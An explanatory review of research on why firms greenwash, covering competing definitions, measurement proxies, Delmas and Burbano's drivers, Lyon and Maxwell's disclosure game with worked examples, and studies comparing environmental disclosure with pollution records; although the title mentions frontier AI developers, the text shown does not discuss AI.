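# Why Firms Greenwash: The Empirical Research on Drivers, and Their Counterparts Among Frontier AI Developers

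## What greenwashing means and how it is measured

Greenwashing is communication that makes people think too favourably of a firm's or product's environmental performance. It ranges from fraud to statements that are true but misleading. Volkswagen promoted its diesel cars as eco-friendly while programming them to detect an emissions test and alter the result. BP advertised its low-carbon energy products without specifying their share of its portfolio. *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing* (Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger, 2025) cites both cases in a review of how researchers measure greenwashing. It also explains that firms have an economic reason to greenwash, because green communication costs less than green technology and can still attract customers and investors.

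Scholars in management, accounting, economics, finance, marketing and law have written about greenwashing for more than three decades without agreeing on a definition. Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions from 332 journal articles. This variety matters for research on why firms greenwash, because the definition a researcher chooses partly determines which firms count as greenwashers. Under the best-known definition, a greenwasher is a heavy polluter that communicates positively about its environmental performance. Other definitions include firms with average or even good environmental records.

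### Three definitions

The best-known definition of greenwashing, from *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011), is poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. The paper sorts firms into four kinds, according to whether their performance is poor ("brown") or good ("green") and whether they advertise it ("vocal") or not ("silent").

| | Poor performance | Good performance |
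|---|---|---|
| **Positive communication** | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
| **No communication** | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

A firm can enter the greenwashing cell by two routes. A vocal green firm can let its performance slip while it keeps advertising, or a silent brown firm can start to advertise. Delmas and Burbano analyse only the second route. They hold performance fixed, partly to keep the analysis simple and partly because a firm can change what it says much faster than what it emits. Every greenwasher in the framework is therefore a poor performer by construction, so researchers cannot use it to find out whether poor performers mislead more often than other firms. It also leaves the first route unexplained. Delmas and Burbano assembled the framework from earlier work in management, sociology and psychology, and did not test it on data.

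Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable facts about environmental or social performance while withholding unfavourable ones. They start from the case of Royal Caribbean, a cruise company that cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress but had installed the systems on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those ships sailed in Alaska, where state law set the strictest standards in the industry. The company's claim was true but left out the other 23 ships. Under this definition, a firm needs both good and bad news to greenwash. In Lyon and Maxwell's economic model, a firm that knows only of failures stays silent because it has nothing favourable to disclose. Delmas and Burbano would count a uniformly dirty company as a greenwasher if it made positive claims about its environmental performance,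 but in this model such a company cannot greenwash.

Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, find both definitions too narrow. Delmas and Burbano's definition assumes that a firm's environmental performance and its communication can each be judged good or bad overall. Lyon and Maxwell's covers only verifiable facts, so it leaves out vague claims and images, which can mislead people without disclosing anything. Mazda, for example, used the Lorax, a Dr. Seuss character who speaks for the trees, to endorse its engine technology with a "Certified Truffula Tree Seal of Approval". Shell showed flowers growing out of a smokestack until the British environment department made it withdraw the image. Lyon and Montgomery therefore define greenwashing as any communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs about an organisation's environmental performance, practices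 or products.

Greenwashing can work through many mechanisms. A company can set up a sustainability department and give it too few staff to do anything. Shoppers who learn that a firm's products are organic may assume that it also runs on renewable energy, though the firm never claimed so. A firm can also keep its promise and still mislead, if the promised action does little for the goal it is supposed to serve. Lyon and Montgomery give the example of adopting biofuels to reduce global warming. Under their definition, greenwashing also depends on the audience. If most consumers take "all natural" to mean organic, using the phrase for a product that isn't organic misleads them, whatever the firm intended.

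Four invented firms show how far apart the definitions lie.

| Firm | Poor performance plus positive communication (Delmas and Burbano) | Selective disclosure (Lyon and Maxwell) | Overly positive beliefs (Lyon and Montgomery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heavy polluter fills its advertisements with forests and publishes no figures | Yes | No | Yes, if viewers believe it |
| A firm with a good overall record reports falling emissions and omits a chemical leak | No | Yes | Yes, if readers overrate it as a result |
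| A firm with a good record calls a product "all natural" and buyers take it for organic | No | No | Yes |
| A heavy polluter advertises a real cut in emissions and publishes all its bad figures alongside | Yes | No | No, if readers take in the figures |

Lyon and Montgomery's definition is the closest to everyday usage and covers most of what the other two do. It is also the hardest to apply, because researchers must know both what people believe and what they ought to believe.

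### Firms, products and intent

Greenwashing can involve claims about a whole company or about a single product. Delmas and Burbano's example of firm-level greenwashing is General Electric's "Ecomagination" campaign, which advertised the company's environmental work while the company lobbied against new clean-air requirements from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their product-level example is ten LG Electronics refrigerator models that carried Energy Star, a government-backed certification for energy-efficient goods, but had wrong energy figures on their labels and did not meet the standard.

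The two cases call for different evidence. An engineer can test a refrigerator against the label's threshold, and the result holds whatever LG's overall environmental record. No comparable test exists for General Electric as a whole. Its advertising conflicts with its lobbying, and the contradiction doesn't involve a pollution figure, so even this standard example doesn't quite fit a definition based on poor performance. Koch and Denner found both product-level and company-level definitions among those they collected, along with a third group about a firm's practices or actions. A high rate of misleading product labels is therefore weak evidence of which companies mislead the public about themselves.

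Scholars also disagree on whether a firm must mean to mislead. Accountancy Europe's *Types of greenwashing* (2026) places cases on a continuum from negligence through recklessness to fraud. *An Integrated Framework to Assess Greenwashing* (Nemes, Stabinsky and colleagues, 2021) includes the words "intentionally or not" in its definition. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational methods for finding greenwashing in text, adopts a definition that implies intent but acknowledges that many cases come from error or poor communication by companies trying to report properly. Intent matters when explaining why firms greenwash. A wish to win over investors can explain a calculated omission, but not a false claim that a marketing department wrote without asking the engineers. Delmas and Burbano allow for such accidents by listing poor communication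 within the firm as a driver, alongside consumer demand and weak regulation.

Some firms do the opposite of greenwashing. They deliberately keep quiet about environmental goals or achievements (greenhushing) or report less than they have achieved (brownwashing). Koch and Denner observe that definitions of greenwashing as a gap between claims and practice rarely specify the direction of the gap. Read literally, these definitions would also count a firm that understates its performance as a greenwasher.

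### Five ways to measure it

A researcher who wants to compare hundreds of firms cannot survey what the public believes about each one, and has to use a proxy. Lublóy and colleagues found 120 such measures in 111 studies, of which 52 dealt with Chinese firms and 20 with American ones. All but nine of the measures identify firms that look likely to be greenwashing, without establishing that any particular incident took place. About half of the studies also include social and governance matters, which together with environmental ones make up the "ESG" criteria that investors and rating agencies use. A firm's "greenwashing" figure in such a study may therefore partly reflect its labour practices or its board.

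Some measures use disclosure alone. Researchers compare the share of relevant environmental indicators that a firm publishes with the share of its estimated environmental damage that those indicators cover. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) did this for 4,750 public companies. A firm that reports a dozen minor items and omits its main pollutant gets a high score for selective disclosure. Lublóy and colleagues point out that a firm could halve all its pollution, report the same items, and get the same score, because the measure doesn't include performance.

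Researchers can also compare a firm's voluntary reports with compulsory records, such as emissions registers and lists of fines. Xia and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Lublóy and colleagues describe, counted a company as a greenwasher if it had received an environmental penalty and left the penalty out of its reports. This method comes closest to direct evidence of greenwashing. But it works only for the pollutants, industries and countries that have such records, and it finds little greenwashing where nearly every penalty becomes public anyway.

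The most common measure, used in 30 of the 111 studies, is the score gap, which is a firm's standardised disclosure score minus its standardised performance score. Researchers take both scores from commercial data providers. The disclosure score reflects how much data a firm publishes, whether favourable or not. A heavy polluter that publishes all its bad figures therefore gets a large gap, even though it is doing the opposite of what Lyon and Maxwell call greenwashing.

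Other researchers count public accusations. RepRisk, a company that sells data on corporate risks, screens more than 100,000 public sources for incidents, and its records for 2010 to 2021 contain 9,952 cases of misleading communication on the environment. Unlike a score gap, each case refers to an event that somebody reported. The records omit greenwashing that nobody noticed, and prominent companies probably draw disproportionate attention. The totals also depend on the counting method. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's financial markets regulator, found 257 controversies when it searched RepRisk's incident descriptions for the word "greenwashing" and 630 when its experts read and classified the descriptions.

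Finally, researchers code the content of reports, websites and advertisements, by hand or by machine. Nemes and colleagues drew up a checklist of 14 kinds of misleading claim. *Testing the greenwashing assessment framework* (Hill, Nemes and colleagues, 2025) reports the checklist's first empirical test and proposes revisions to it. Coders can pick up the vague wording and imagery that numerical measures leave out, but a coder who has only the text can't tell whether a claim is false. Calamai and colleagues report low agreement between coders on the subtler questions and, after reviewing 61 works, found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases for checking automated classifications.

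The choice of measure affects which firms appear to greenwash. RepRisk's classification, which is close to Delmas and Burbano's definition, requires both an environmental problem and a misleading statement, so it seldom includes firms with clean records. Measures of selective disclosure don't require poor environmental performance, so researchers can use them to test whether dirtier firms mislead more. Using such a measure, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou found that more environmentally damaging firms disclosed less selectively.

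### Correlates and causes

Delmas and Burbano use "driver" to mean something that leads a firm to greenwash more than it otherwise would. Most empirical studies can show only that firms with some characteristic score higher on a measure of greenwashing, which can happen for several reasons even if the characteristic is not a driver.

If firms under heavy attack from activists make more exaggerated claims, the cause is hard to identify, because activist pressure might provoke exaggeration, but exaggeration certainly attracts activists. Delmas and Burbano report that a Canadian campaign against salmon farming targeted the supermarket chain Safeway because the company had proclaimed itself a good environmentalist. The campaign then parodied Safeway's "Ingredients for Life" slogan in a large *New York Times* advertisement headed "Ingredients for Extinction". In a dataset, Safeway would appear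 as a vocal firm with many critics, with no indication of which came first.

A third factor, such as industry, may affect both the supposed driver and the score gap. Disclosure habits and environmental performance differ a good deal between industries, and so does the score gap. If oil companies had both larger boards and larger score gaps than software companies, a study that pooled them would find a correlation between board size and greenwashing even if board size had no effect on it. Most researchers who use the score gap adjust for industry, but they can't adjust for factors they haven't measured, such as a chief executive's honesty.

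Some correlations come from the measure itself. Researchers subtract the performance score to obtain the score gap, so poor performance automatically widens the gap. A finding that poor performers "greenwash more" on this measure therefore follows partly from the formula. Measures of selective disclosure have a milder version of this problem. Lublóy and colleagues, following Marquis and his co-authors, note that managers who are short of time may produce a lopsided report without intending to deceive. A correlation with the size of a firm's reporting staff, for example, could then reflect competence more than motive.

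Stronger evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a rule change or other outside event affects some firms but not similar ones. If the two groups followed parallel trends before the event and diverged after it, the event is a plausible cause. Researchers still have to check why the measure changed, because a drop in selective disclosure after a new rule could mean that firms began publishing bad news or that they stopped publishing good news. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, for example, stronger activist pressure reduces greenwashing but also leads some firms to disclose less about their environmental performance.

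## Theories of why firms greenwash

Two theories of greenwashing published in 2011 point to different kinds of firm. Delmas and Burbano list the pressures and habits that could lead a heavy polluter to advertise itself as green. Lyon and Maxwell model a manager who has both good and bad environmental news and must choose how much of it to publish. In their model, managers of firms with middling reputations are the most tempted to hide the bad news.

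### Drivers outside the firm

Delmas and Burbano sort the drivers of greenwashing into three levels: external (regulators, activists and markets), organisational (features of the firm) and individual (how managers think). They regard weak regulation as the most important driver.

When they wrote, the only US federal rule on greenwashing was a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which covered advertising for products and services. No rule covered misleading statements about a firm's overall environmental record. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. An advertiser that ignored an order to stop risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, so for a large company the expected penalty for a misleading claim was close to zero.

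Firms also had trouble predicting which claims would bring a charge. In 2009 the FTC charged the retailer Kmart over disposable plates it sold as biodegradable. The plates may well have broken down in compost, but most people throw such plates in the rubbish, and in a landfill or an incinerator they would not decompose within a reasonable time. The agency conceded that by this standard even a piece of fruit or a vegetable might not count as biodegradable. Delmas and Burbano treat this uncertainty as another reason the law failed to deter greenwashing. When they discuss stricter rules, they also raise the possibility that a cautious firm, unsure what the law allows, may drop a true and useful claim.

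Activists and journalists deter some greenwashing where legal penalties are weak. They can easily publicise a misleading claim, and a firm that expects exposure has a reason to stay quiet. Activists called a boycott of Green Mountain, for example, because it marketed electricity from polluting combustion as green energy. But exposure alone can damage only a firm's reputation. Delmas and Burbano argue that the threat of exposure would deter far more greenwashing if exposure also led to legal penalties.

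Consumers and investors give firms a motive to greenwash. Many of them prefer green firms but can't observe environmental performance directly, so they reward firms that look green, and a polluter can get part of that reward by making green claims. Competitors add to the pressure, because firms copy rivals they consider successful. The bank UBS adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report found that it lagged behind competitors in making public commitments. This is evidence that firms imitate each other's public positions, but not that UBS was greenwashing, because it may have meant what it said.

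### Drivers inside the firm

A firm's size, industry and profits affect both what it can gain from greenwashing and what it risks. A maker of consumer goods gains more from a green image than a supplier of industrial parts, but is also more exposed to FTC action and boycotts. Large listed companies attract both ethical investors and activists. Profitable firms can more easily absorb a fine or a scandal. For most of these characteristics, Delmas and Burbano describe a benefit and a cost without estimating which is larger, so their framework does not clearly predict whether big companies greenwash more than small ones.

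Managers respond to what their employer rewards. Business ethics researchers have blamed arbitrary financial targets for General Electric's fraud on a missile-warhead contract in 1985. They have also linked Eastern Airlines' rewards for punctuality and penalties for lateness to the falsified maintenance records that led to indictments in 1990. Delmas and Burbano reason by analogy that a marketing department with a quota of green messages has little reason to check whether they are true. Misconduct also varies with a firm's ethical climate, meaning the kind of reasoning that staff expect of one another. It is more common where staff expect decisions to serve self-interest than where they expect them to follow principles or serve the general good.

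Other organisational drivers can lead to greenwashing without bad intent. Poor communication between departments produces accidental exaggerations. Inertia is another driver, because large, old organisations change slowly. A chief executive can announce a greener company long before its factories change, and the announcement is misleading until they do. Delmas and Burbano give the example of Bob Dudley, who took over BP after the 2010 explosion at the Macondo oil well. The press accused him of talking about safety without improving it, but Delmas and Burbano suggest that he may have intended changes that took longer than he expected.

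At the individual level, Delmas and Burbano name three habits of thought. One is narrow framing, the tendency to make decisions one at a time. A manager might approve a green campaign without working out what the firm would have to do to make it true, or count this year's extra sales and ignore later damage to the firm's reputation.

Hyperbolic discounting means being very impatient about the near future and much more patient about the distant future, which leads people to break their own plans. For example, a manager advertises a commitment today and sincerely intends to pay for it next year. When next year comes, paying immediately is as unattractive as it was before, so the manager postpones it again while the advertisement keeps running.

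Optimistic bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. In a survey of new entrepreneurs, 80% put their own chance of success at 70% or better, and a third said they were certain to succeed. On average, they gave businesses like their own a 59% chance. A manager with the same bias would overestimate how many new customers a green claim would bring and underestimate the risk of exposure.

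Weak regulation strengthens many of these drivers. When nobody verifies environmental claims, consumers and investors can't tell a green firm from a polluter that claims to be green, so they reward both. A firm that expects no penalty has little reason to train its staff, change its bonus scheme or make its marketers consult its engineers. Psychologists find that the three habits of thought affect decisions more when people have poor information, and erratic enforcement leaves managers unsure of the consequences of a claim. This is why Delmas and Burbano count regulation as both a direct and an indirect driver.

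### What the framework can and cannot explain

Delmas and Burbano's evidence comes from military contracts, airline maintenance, start-ups and household saving, so their framework is best read as a list of hypotheses about greenwashing.

The framework is also hard to refute as it stands. Investor pressure would explain a finding that large firms greenwash more, and activist scrutiny would explain a finding that they greenwash less. Some later researchers have narrowed the framework into claims that data could contradict. For instance, *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) turns the framework's two dimensions into continuous scales of "talk" and "walk" and tests eight hypotheses.

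Holding environmental performance fixed causes a further difficulty. Delmas and Burbano argue that slow organisations and procrastinating managers greenwash because they announce an improvement and then fail to deliver it. Greenwashing of this kind depends on whether performance changes as promised, so a theory that treats performance as given can't predict when firms will keep their promises. The assumption suits short-term decisions about advertising better than pledges that take years to carry out.

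### Lyon and Maxwell's disclosure game

Lyon and Maxwell model how a publicly listed firm weighs the reward for looking green against the risk of exposure. The firm has two activities, each of which turns out to be an environmental success or failure.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Chance that an activity succeeds |
| θ | Chance that the manager already knows an activity's outcome when reporting |
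| u, d | What a success and a failure are worth to the firm (u is larger) |
| α | Chance that an activist uncovers and punishes a hidden failure |
| P | Cost of that punishment to the firm |
| η | αP/(u − d): the expected penalty, as a share of the most the firm could gain by hiding a failure |

The game has three stages. In the first, everybody knows r, which serves as the firm's reputation. In the second, the manager learns some, all or none of the outcomes and decides what to publish, and investors set the share price. In the third, all outcomes become public. The manager wants the highest possible share price in the second stage, for instance because a bonus is tied to it. The manager can leave things out, but anything published must be true, since outsiders can verify it.

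Greenwashing can benefit a firm in this model only because the manager may not know both outcomes. If investors were sure that the manager knew both, they would treat any missing result as a failure, and hiding a failure would gain nothing. When θ is below 1, the manager may not have the missing result yet, so investors can't be sure that a manager who omits a result is hiding a failure.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist punishes firms for hypocrisy rather than for pollution. If a firm reports a success in one activity and omits the other, the activist investigates. If the firm is hiding a failure, the investigation uncovers it with probability α, and the resulting boycott or publicity campaign imposes a penalty P on the firm. A firm that reports nothing is not investigated. Lyon and Maxwell chose this rule because it matches how they saw campaigners behave. At the Johannesburg Earth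 Summit in 2002, activists gave BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" rebranding, while Exxon, for years one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, drew less of their attention.

Most managers in the model have an easy choice. Those who know only of successes publish them, and those who know only of failures publish nothing. A manager who knows of one success and one failure has a harder choice, and can publish both, only the success (which is greenwashing) or neither.

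### When hiding a failure pays

To find the best choice, we can set u = 1 and d = 0, so a success adds 1 to the firm's value and a failure adds nothing. If investors expect a manager with mixed news to hide the failure, they have to put a value on any activity missing from a report.

An activity is missing unless the manager knows that it succeeded. A known success has probability rθ, so a missing activity has probability 1 − rθ. Some missing activities are successes that the manager hasn't heard about yet, and these have probability r(1 − θ). The chance that a missing activity is a success is therefore

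q = r(1 − θ) / (1 − rθ).

Investors value each missing activity at q. The manager's three options are then worth:

- 1 for publishing both outcomes (1 for the success and 0 for the failure)
- 1 + q − η for publishing only the success (1 for the success and q for the missing activity, less the expected penalty)
- 2q for publishing nothing (q for each missing activity)

Hiding the failure beats publishing both outcomes if q is greater than η. It beats silence if 1 + q − η is greater than 2q, which means that q must be less than 1 − η. Greenwashing is therefore the manager's settled choice only if

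η < q < 1 − η.

Hiding the failure raises the value of that activity from 0 to q, and publishing the success raises the value of the other from q to 1. The manager risks the penalty only by doing both, so doing both is worthwhile only if each gain exceeds the expected penalty, η. The two gains, q and 1 − q, add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed η once it reaches one half.

The next table shows the results of the three options for firms with different reputations, when the manager has a 50% chance of knowing each outcome (θ = 0.5) and the expected penalty is 0.2. The input values are invented, and the results are calculated from equations 3 to 5 of Lyon and Maxwell's paper.

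| Chance of success (r) | Publish both | Publish only the success | Publish nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.11 | Publish both |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.86 | Publish only the success |
| 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 1.88 | Publish nothing |

Investors already expect the firm in the first row to do badly. Publishing a success raises its value, and admitting a failure barely lowers it, so the firm has no reason to risk a scandal by hiding the failure. Investors expect the firm in the last row to succeed at nearly everything. Publishing a success would barely raise its value, while admitting a failure would lower it a lot, so the firm discloses nothing and relies on its reputation. The firm in the middle row gains by publishing its success and hiding its failure, because the success impresses investors and they give the undisclosed activity some benefit of the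 doubt.

The same arithmetic gives the range of reputations at which firms greenwash. With θ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, a manager with mixed news always hides the failure if r is between 0.33 and 0.89. If the expected penalty doubles to 0.4, the range shrinks to 0.57–0.75.

| Behaviour of a manager with mixed news (θ = 0.5) | r when η = 0.2 | r when η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always publishes both | Below 0.20 | Below 0.40 |
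| Sometimes publishes both, sometimes hides the failure | 0.20 to 0.33 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Always hides the failure | 0.33 to 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Sometimes hides the failure, sometimes publishes nothing | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.88 |
| Always publishes nothing | Above 0.95 | Above 0.88 |

In the second and fourth rows, neither always publishing failures nor always hiding them is stable. Consider a firm with r = 0.25 and an expected penalty of 0.2 that reports one success and nothing about its other activity. If investors expected the firm to publish everything, they would value the unreported activity at 0.25, so hiding a failure would be profitable. If they expected it to hide failures, they would value that activity at about 0.14, and hiding would no longer be profitable. In equilibrium, the manager hides the failure a third of the time, and investors lower their valuation just enough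 to make hiding and publishing equally profitable.

Honest firms bear part of the cost of greenwashing. Suppose a firm has r = 0.6, and its manager knows that one activity succeeded but has no information about the other. Such a firm is worth 1.6 on average, but investors pay only 1.43 because some firms that publish the same report are hiding a failure. Those firms are worth 1 and also sell for 1.43. Investors pay the right price on average, so the greenwashers' gain in share price comes from firms that disclosed everything they knew.

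Middling firms also have more opportunities to greenwash, because a firm that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails seldom has mixed news. If θ is 0.5, the manager knows of one success and one failure in one case in eight when r is 0.5, but in only about one in 22 when r is 0.9.

Lyon and Maxwell's r differs slightly from "poor" or "good" performance in Delmas and Burbano's framework. In their model, every greenwasher has the same known record when it reports, one success and one failure. The firms differ in what the public expected of them, and those expectations are correct on average. The game therefore can't start with a heavy polluter that has an undeserved green reputation, which is the firm most people picture when they hear "greenwashing".

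### What more scrutiny does

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, greater activist pressure (a higher α or P) always reduces greenwashing, but what a firm does instead varies. When the expected penalty in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.4, a firm with r = 0.35 switches from hiding its failure to publishing both outcomes, so the public learns about the failure sooner. A firm with r = 0.88 switches from hiding its failure to publishing nothing, so the public no longer learns about its success.

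Lyon and Maxwell call firms with poor prospects and good internal information "informed browns", and well-regarded firms that don't measure their own impact closely "uninformed greens". The boundary between them lies at r = 1/(2 − θ), which is 0.67 when the manager has an even chance of knowing each outcome. Campaigners who want more disclosure should target informed browns, because pressure on uninformed greens may only lead them to keep quiet. Researchers have since tested this prediction on firms' voluntary reports.

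Many firms also run an environmental management system, a set of procedures for tracking and managing their environmental impact. In the model, such a system gives managers better information and so raises θ. If θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the expected penalty stays at 0.2, the range in which managers always hide a failure moves from 0.33–0.89 to 0.71–0.98. The range shrinks by more than half, and firms with poor or average prospects drop out of it, because investors know that the manager almost certainly has the figures and treat a missing result as bad news.

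This gives firms a reason not to install such systems, because a manager who can't plead ignorance is less able to withhold information. Lyon and Maxwell argue that governments may need to encourage the systems even if they don't directly improve environmental performance. They cite Delmas, who found that many US companies declined to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, to limit public access to internal information. The model leaves out the systems' other benefits, such as easier compliance with the law, so it can't predict how many firms would adopt one.

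The model also offers an explanation for a long-running disagreement among researchers, some of whom had found that firms with higher toxic emissions disclose more about the environment, and others that they disclose less. Lyon and Maxwell argue that neither pattern should hold everywhere, because greener firms have more successes to publish but, under pressure, are also more likely to say nothing when their news is mixed.

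The second effect can outweigh the first. If the penalty is high enough to stop all greenwashing and θ is 0.5, a firm with r = 0.65 publishes 0.76 outcomes on average and a firm with r = 0.70 publishes 0.60, because the slightly better firm publishes nothing when it has one success and one failure. Researchers who compare performance with disclosure therefore also need to measure activist pressure and allow for opposite effects on good and bad performers.

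As evidence for the model, Lyon and Maxwell note that major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989. This fits the prediction that scrutiny makes firms with poor prospects disclose more. But the amount of space doesn't show whether companies had stopped hiding their failures or had added more good news, and only the first would mean less greenwashing. Any theory in which firms defend themselves under attack would also predict more environmental coverage.

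### What the game leaves out

Managers in Lyon and Maxwell's model can't lie, so the theory doesn't cover Volkswagen's emissions software or a false energy label. They also can't choose their projects, whereas a real firm can pick a cheap project that is sure to succeed but does little good, then advertise it. Lyon and Maxwell identify this choice as a question for later work.

The model's activist follows a fixed rule and has no goals, whereas real campaigners choose targets based on publicity, donations and their chance of winning. A famous firm therefore probably faces a higher α than an obscure one with the same r. If well-regarded firms are also the famous ones, the range in which firms greenwash would shift towards weaker reputations. Investors can also act as enforcers. In the model in *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024), green investors push firms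 to inflate their environmental scores, but also restrain them by penalising revealed controversies.

Lyon and Maxwell also assume that investors draw the correct conclusion from silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silent Greenwashing* (2024) disputes this for consumers who believe what they want to be true. In its example, shoppers assume that milk with no stated origin comes from nearby, so a seller of New Zealand milk gains by leaving the origin off the label. If buyers think this way, the firms that Lyon and Maxwell expect to go silent may still be misleading people, and scrutiny that makes firms go silent achieves less than it does in their model.

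Boffa, De Bortoli and Nicolodi (2026), in *Green and guilty*, drop the assumption that performance is fixed. In their model, a firm chooses its price, its real environmental investment and the level of investment it claims. Greenwashing is the difference between the claimed and real investment. Consumers partly see the real investment and partly believe the claim, in proportions that depend on their sophistication. Larger investments and larger exaggerations both cost the firm more.

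In this model greenwashing and real investment rise together. Both attract customers, and the cost of either is the same however many units the firm sells. A firm that has won customers through real improvements therefore earns more from each further exaggeration, because the higher perceived quality applies to more sales. The most profitable level of exaggeration works out as

exaggeration = (1 − s) × (cost of real investment ÷ cost of exaggeration) × real investment,

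where s runs from 0 for consumers who believe every claim to 1 for consumers who see the truth. If the two costs are equal and s is 0.5, the firm exaggerates by half of what it really invests.

This result contradicts the common view that firms greenwash instead of improving. It also complicates policy, because informing consumers can reduce real investment. For a monopolist with independent products, with the model's remaining parameters set to 1, exaggeration falls from 0.5 to zero as consumers go from fully credulous to fully informed, but real investment also falls, from 0.5 to 0.33. Without the extra sales that exaggeration brought, the firm has less reason to invest. Boffa and colleagues suggest combining measures against greenwashing with minimum environmental standards.

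When two products are substitutes, rivals that compete on price invest more and exaggerate more than a monopolist that sells both products. When the products are complements, such as printers and ink, the monopolist invests more and exaggerates more.

The link between investment and exaggeration depends on the assumptions that consumers give a firm's claims the same weight however often it misleads them, and that no activist or regulator ever exposes it. The model also assumes that competing firms are identical, so it doesn't directly compare a clean firm with a dirty rival in the same market. Boffa and colleagues used no data and call for an empirical test. A suitable natural experiment would be a change that made real investment cheaper for only some firms. Those firms should then exaggerate more if Boffa and colleagues are right, and less if greenwashing replaces real improvement.

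## Disclosure compared with pollution records

Since 1980, accounting researchers have compared what companies publish about the environment with how much they pollute. Some have found that heavy polluters publish more than clean firms, as one might expect if the typical greenwasher is a heavy polluter that presents itself as green. Others have found the reverse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

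### Two rival predictions

In legitimacy theory, a company needs public acceptance to operate. A poor environmental record puts that acceptance at risk, so the company publishes favourable material to protect it. The theory therefore predicts that poor performers disclose more than good ones.

Voluntary disclosure theory predicts that firms with better environmental performance disclose more. Investors can't observe that performance directly and might value a good firm as if it were average, so a good performer publishes evidence of its record to set itself apart. Poor performers stay quiet because false disclosure is costly.

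The two theories apply to different kinds of disclosure. Publishing evidence sets a firm with a good record apart only if a firm with a poor record can't publish the same thing, so the evidence has to be something outsiders can check. A firm that wants to reassure the public can be much vaguer. Even so, many researchers combined everything a firm published into one score.

Neither prediction is strictly about greenwashing, because a polluter that publishes a lot may be misleading people or may be answering its critics with accurate figures.

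### The main tests

The earliest studies, reviewed in *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016), found no significant relation between disclosure and pollution records. In 1980, Ingram and Frazier compared the annual reports of 40 firms with ratings from the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit that evaluated companies' social performance, and found no significant association. Two research teams found none in 1982 either, with samples of 37 and 26 firms. Dennis Patten, an accounting researcher, later objected that the Council's ratings covered only four industries and that the studies did not account for firm size or industry, although large firms and firms in polluting industries disclose more anyway.

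Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, controlled for firm size and industry and found that firms with worse toxic-release records disclosed more. Cho and Patten (2007), in *The role of environmental disclosures as tools of legitimacy*, also found more disclosure among poor performers. Al-Tuwaijri, Christensen and Hughes (2004) and Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, found that better performers disclosed more. Dawkins and Fraas (2011), in *Coming Clean*, found the same for climate change disclosure among the large US companies in the S&P 500.

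| Study | Firms | Measure of performance | Disclosure counted | Who disclosed more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patten | 131 US firms, from polluting and other industries | Toxic releases in 1988 | Environmental content of 1990 annual reports | Poor performers |
| Cho and Patten | Groups matched by size, from polluting and other industries | Ratings by KLD, a research firm | Items in financial reports, except those on litigation | Poor performers |
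| Al-Tuwaijri and co-authors | 198 firms from the S&P 500 | Share of toxic waste recycled | Pollution-related items, scored for presence and quality | Good performers |
| Clarkson and colleagues | 191 firms in the five most polluting US industries | Toxic emissions and treatment of toxic waste | Voluntary items in environmental and social reports and on websites | Good performers |
| Dawkins and Fraas | S&P 500 companies | Published ratings | Voluntary disclosure on climate change | Good performers |

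The timing of Patten's data supports the legitimacy explanation. The toxic-release figures for 1988 became public in 1990, the year of the annual reports he examined, so firms with high releases had a new reason to defend themselves.

Dawkins and Fraas also looked at visibility, meaning how much attention the media paid to a company and to climate change. Both kinds altered the link between environmental performance and disclosure. Two firms with the same environmental record may therefore disclose different amounts because journalists write about only one of them.

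### Hard figures and soft claims

Clarkson and colleagues built their index from the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets widely used standards for sustainability reports. Although good performers disclosed more overall, some patterns in the data fitted only legitimacy theory. A Rotman School of Management press release about the research, *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most, Says New Study* (2007), describes one of them. Companies that disclosed because of bad press tended to offer "soft" information that is difficult to verify, such as a statement that they have an environmental policy. They offered less "hard" information, such as a comparison of their performance with the industry average.

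With this distinction, both theories can be right, each about a different kind of content. Suppose a clean firm publishes ten hard items and three soft ones, while a dirty firm publishes two hard items and eight soft ones. The clean firm discloses more hard items and more items in total (13 to 10), while the dirty firm discloses more soft items. If the dirty firm adds four soft items, it has the higher total, 14 to 13, though readers learn nothing more about its pollution.

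Hummel and Schlick (2016), in *The Relationship between Sustainability Performance and Sustainability Disclosure*, tested the idea on 195 listed European companies. They checked each company's reporting for 2011 against 14 environmental and social indicators, such as energy use, waste and staff turnover. Disclosure on an indicator counted as high-quality if the company gave figures for the whole business that met the Global Reporting Initiative's minimum requirements. Any other disclosure counted as low-quality, and a company got no point for an indicator it didn't report on. Better performers had more high-quality disclosures and poorer performers had more low-quality ones, as the two theories together predict.

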